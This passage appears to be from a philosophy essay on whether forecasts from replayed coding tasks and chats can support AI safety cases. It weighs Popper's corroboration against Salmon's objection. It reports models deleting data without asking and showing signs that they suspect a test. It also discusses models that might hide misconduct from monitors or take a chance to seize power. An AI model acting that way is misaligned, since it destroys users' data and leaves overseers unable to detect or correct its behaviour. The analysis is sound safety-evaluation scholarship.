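OpenAI also replayed coding work by its own staff. The replays suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would be more likely than GPT-5.5 to do things a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. When OpenAI monitored real internal work, it saw increases of similar size. A company has little motive to invent a forecast that its new model will behave worse, so this success is fairly convincing, though the card doesn't give the two figures side by side.

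OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) forecasts that GPT-6 Astra will engage in serious misconduct less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In replays of 54,218 coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misconduct 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But Astra's reasoning contained signs that it thought it was being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. This makes it less likely that Astra improved only because it suspected a test, though it may have had suspicions that didn't appear in its reasoning.

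Coding tasks are harder to replay than chats because the model uses tools, and a second model has to make up what the tools return. For ordinary chats, Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of replays and 5.4% of real conversations as tests. It classed nearly all of the traditional tests correctly.

Forecasts are more convincing when a company's critics can make their own. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to make public. For three recent models, the rates of misconduct they found were on average within a factor of about 3 of those in real use. The errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of misconduct most closely tied to tools and long tasks, which are rare in the old conversations. So outsiders can make rough forecasts about chatbots,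 but they are much less accurate where people's use of models has changed most.

### Salmon's objection

Even if all these forecasts had come true, Popper's account would give nobody a reason to rely on the next one, according to an argument by Wesley Salmon. Popper insisted that corroboration is a report on a theory's past performance and implies nothing about its future performance. Salmon replied in "Rational Prediction" (1981) that people also need predictions they can act on. Someone choosing between a well-tested theory and an untested one that fits everything observed so far wants to know which theory's predictions are more likely to come true. If corroboration is relevant to that, Popper is relying on induction; otherwise, it gives them no reason to act on the well-tested theory.

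*Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction* (Frederick, 2020) reports Popper's replies. Popper agreed that nobody should regard any theory as reliable, but he thought people should act on the best-tested one because it has come out best in a critical discussion. He wrote, "I do not know of anything more 'rational' than a well-conducted critical discussion". Some philosophers who accepted his view of science found this insufficient. Elie Zahar, for example, thought theoretical science could do without a principle of induction but technology could not, because engineers have to judge whether things are reliable.

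David Miller, a philosopher who worked with Popper, defended a stricter version of Popper's view. According to Miller, a decision needs to be right, and giving reasons for it doesn't make it more likely to be right. He thought criticism was for getting rid of bad proposals. Someone who acts on a proposal that has survived criticism cannot show that it will succeed, but Miller thought nobody else could either.

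Frederick thinks that Popper's reply contradicts Popper's own philosophy. Requiring people to act on the best-tested theory makes sense only if that theory will probably go on succeeding, and Popper denied that anyone could know this. Frederick concludes that reason permits people to act on the best-tested theory and equally permits them to act against it, as scientists do whenever they try to refute a theory. His example is Galileo, who built a telescope although the best optical theory of the time ruled it out.

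### Whether to release the model

A company has two models ready for release. It has tried model A on 10,000 customers, and its forecasts of A's behaviour came true. It has not tried model B on anyone, so nothing has refuted the claim that B behaves well. Nearly everyone would say the company should release A rather than B, and a good account of safety cases should explain why.

Popper could say that the claim about A is better tested, but he rejected the kind of inference a regulator would naturally draw from this, that A is less likely to do harm. Miller could say that the proposal to release B is open to an obvious criticism, because nobody has looked for B's faults. That counts against releasing B only if unexamined models tend to do more harm than models that have passed a trial, and people know that from experience. On Frederick's view, reason permits releasing either model, or neither,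 so the regulator has no grounds for telling the company that it may release A but not B.

Frederick's examples make his view look more attractive than it is. If Galileo's telescope had failed, Galileo would have lost some glass and time. Frederick remarks that anyone who wants to refute Galileo's law of falling bodies has other ways to try than jumping from a tenth-storey window. That is true, but his account does not explain why jumping would be a mistake, and the obvious explanation is that the law will probably hold this time too.

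Even a company that follows Popper's method strictly relies on induction when it acts on a failed forecast. Refuting the forecast takes only deduction. If the company predicted at most 150 invented facts per 100,000 responses and the graders found 300, the prediction was false. But withdrawing the model makes sense only if it would have gone on inventing facts next week, and last week's results don't entail that.

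Salmon's objection therefore succeeds against a safety case that replaces induction with corroboration, but not against one whose readers accept induction. For a reviewer who doubts only the company's tests, a successful forecast is independent support for the generalisation premise, as the record of the six earlier models was. She can also use Popper's idea of severity to decide how much each success should count, giving little credit for a forecast that nothing would change.

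### Failures that nobody can afford to observe

Forecasters can build a record only for failures that are fairly common and do limited harm. OpenAI says its replays cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Jones and colleagues' method can estimate rarer behaviour, but only if it already shows up as small probabilities on some test prompts.

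If a safety case forecasts that a model will not cause a catastrophe, the observation that would refute the forecast is the catastrophe itself. A researcher can test the law of falling bodies by dropping a stone instead of jumping, but has no equally good substitute for testing whether a model would pass up a real chance to take power, because any safe test may differ from the real situation in ways that the model can detect.

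A forecast of good behaviour can also appear to come true because the model hides its misconduct. In its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) wrote that it might become more concerned if future models showed much less misconduct, because they might have learned to evade detection. If a company predicts that its monitors will raise 34 flags and they do, that is a severe test of the claim about the number of flags, but a weak test of the claim that the model behaves well, because a model that hides its misconduct could also pass it. To distinguish good behaviour from hidden misconduct, the company would need some other way of finding misconduct, such as planting known examples to see how many the monitors catch.

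Even for common and visible failures, a run of accurate forecasts supports the next one only if the method will work as well for the next model and its users, which is another generalisation premise. The record supporting that premise is short, and developers have good reasons to keep it short. OpenAI improved its simulation after the release of GPT-5.4 and changed it again after making its forecasts for GPT-5.5. Each improvement should make the next forecast more accurate, but it also makes the earlier results less relevant because they came from a different method. A company that left its simulation unchanged could build a longer record, but it would make worse forecasts.
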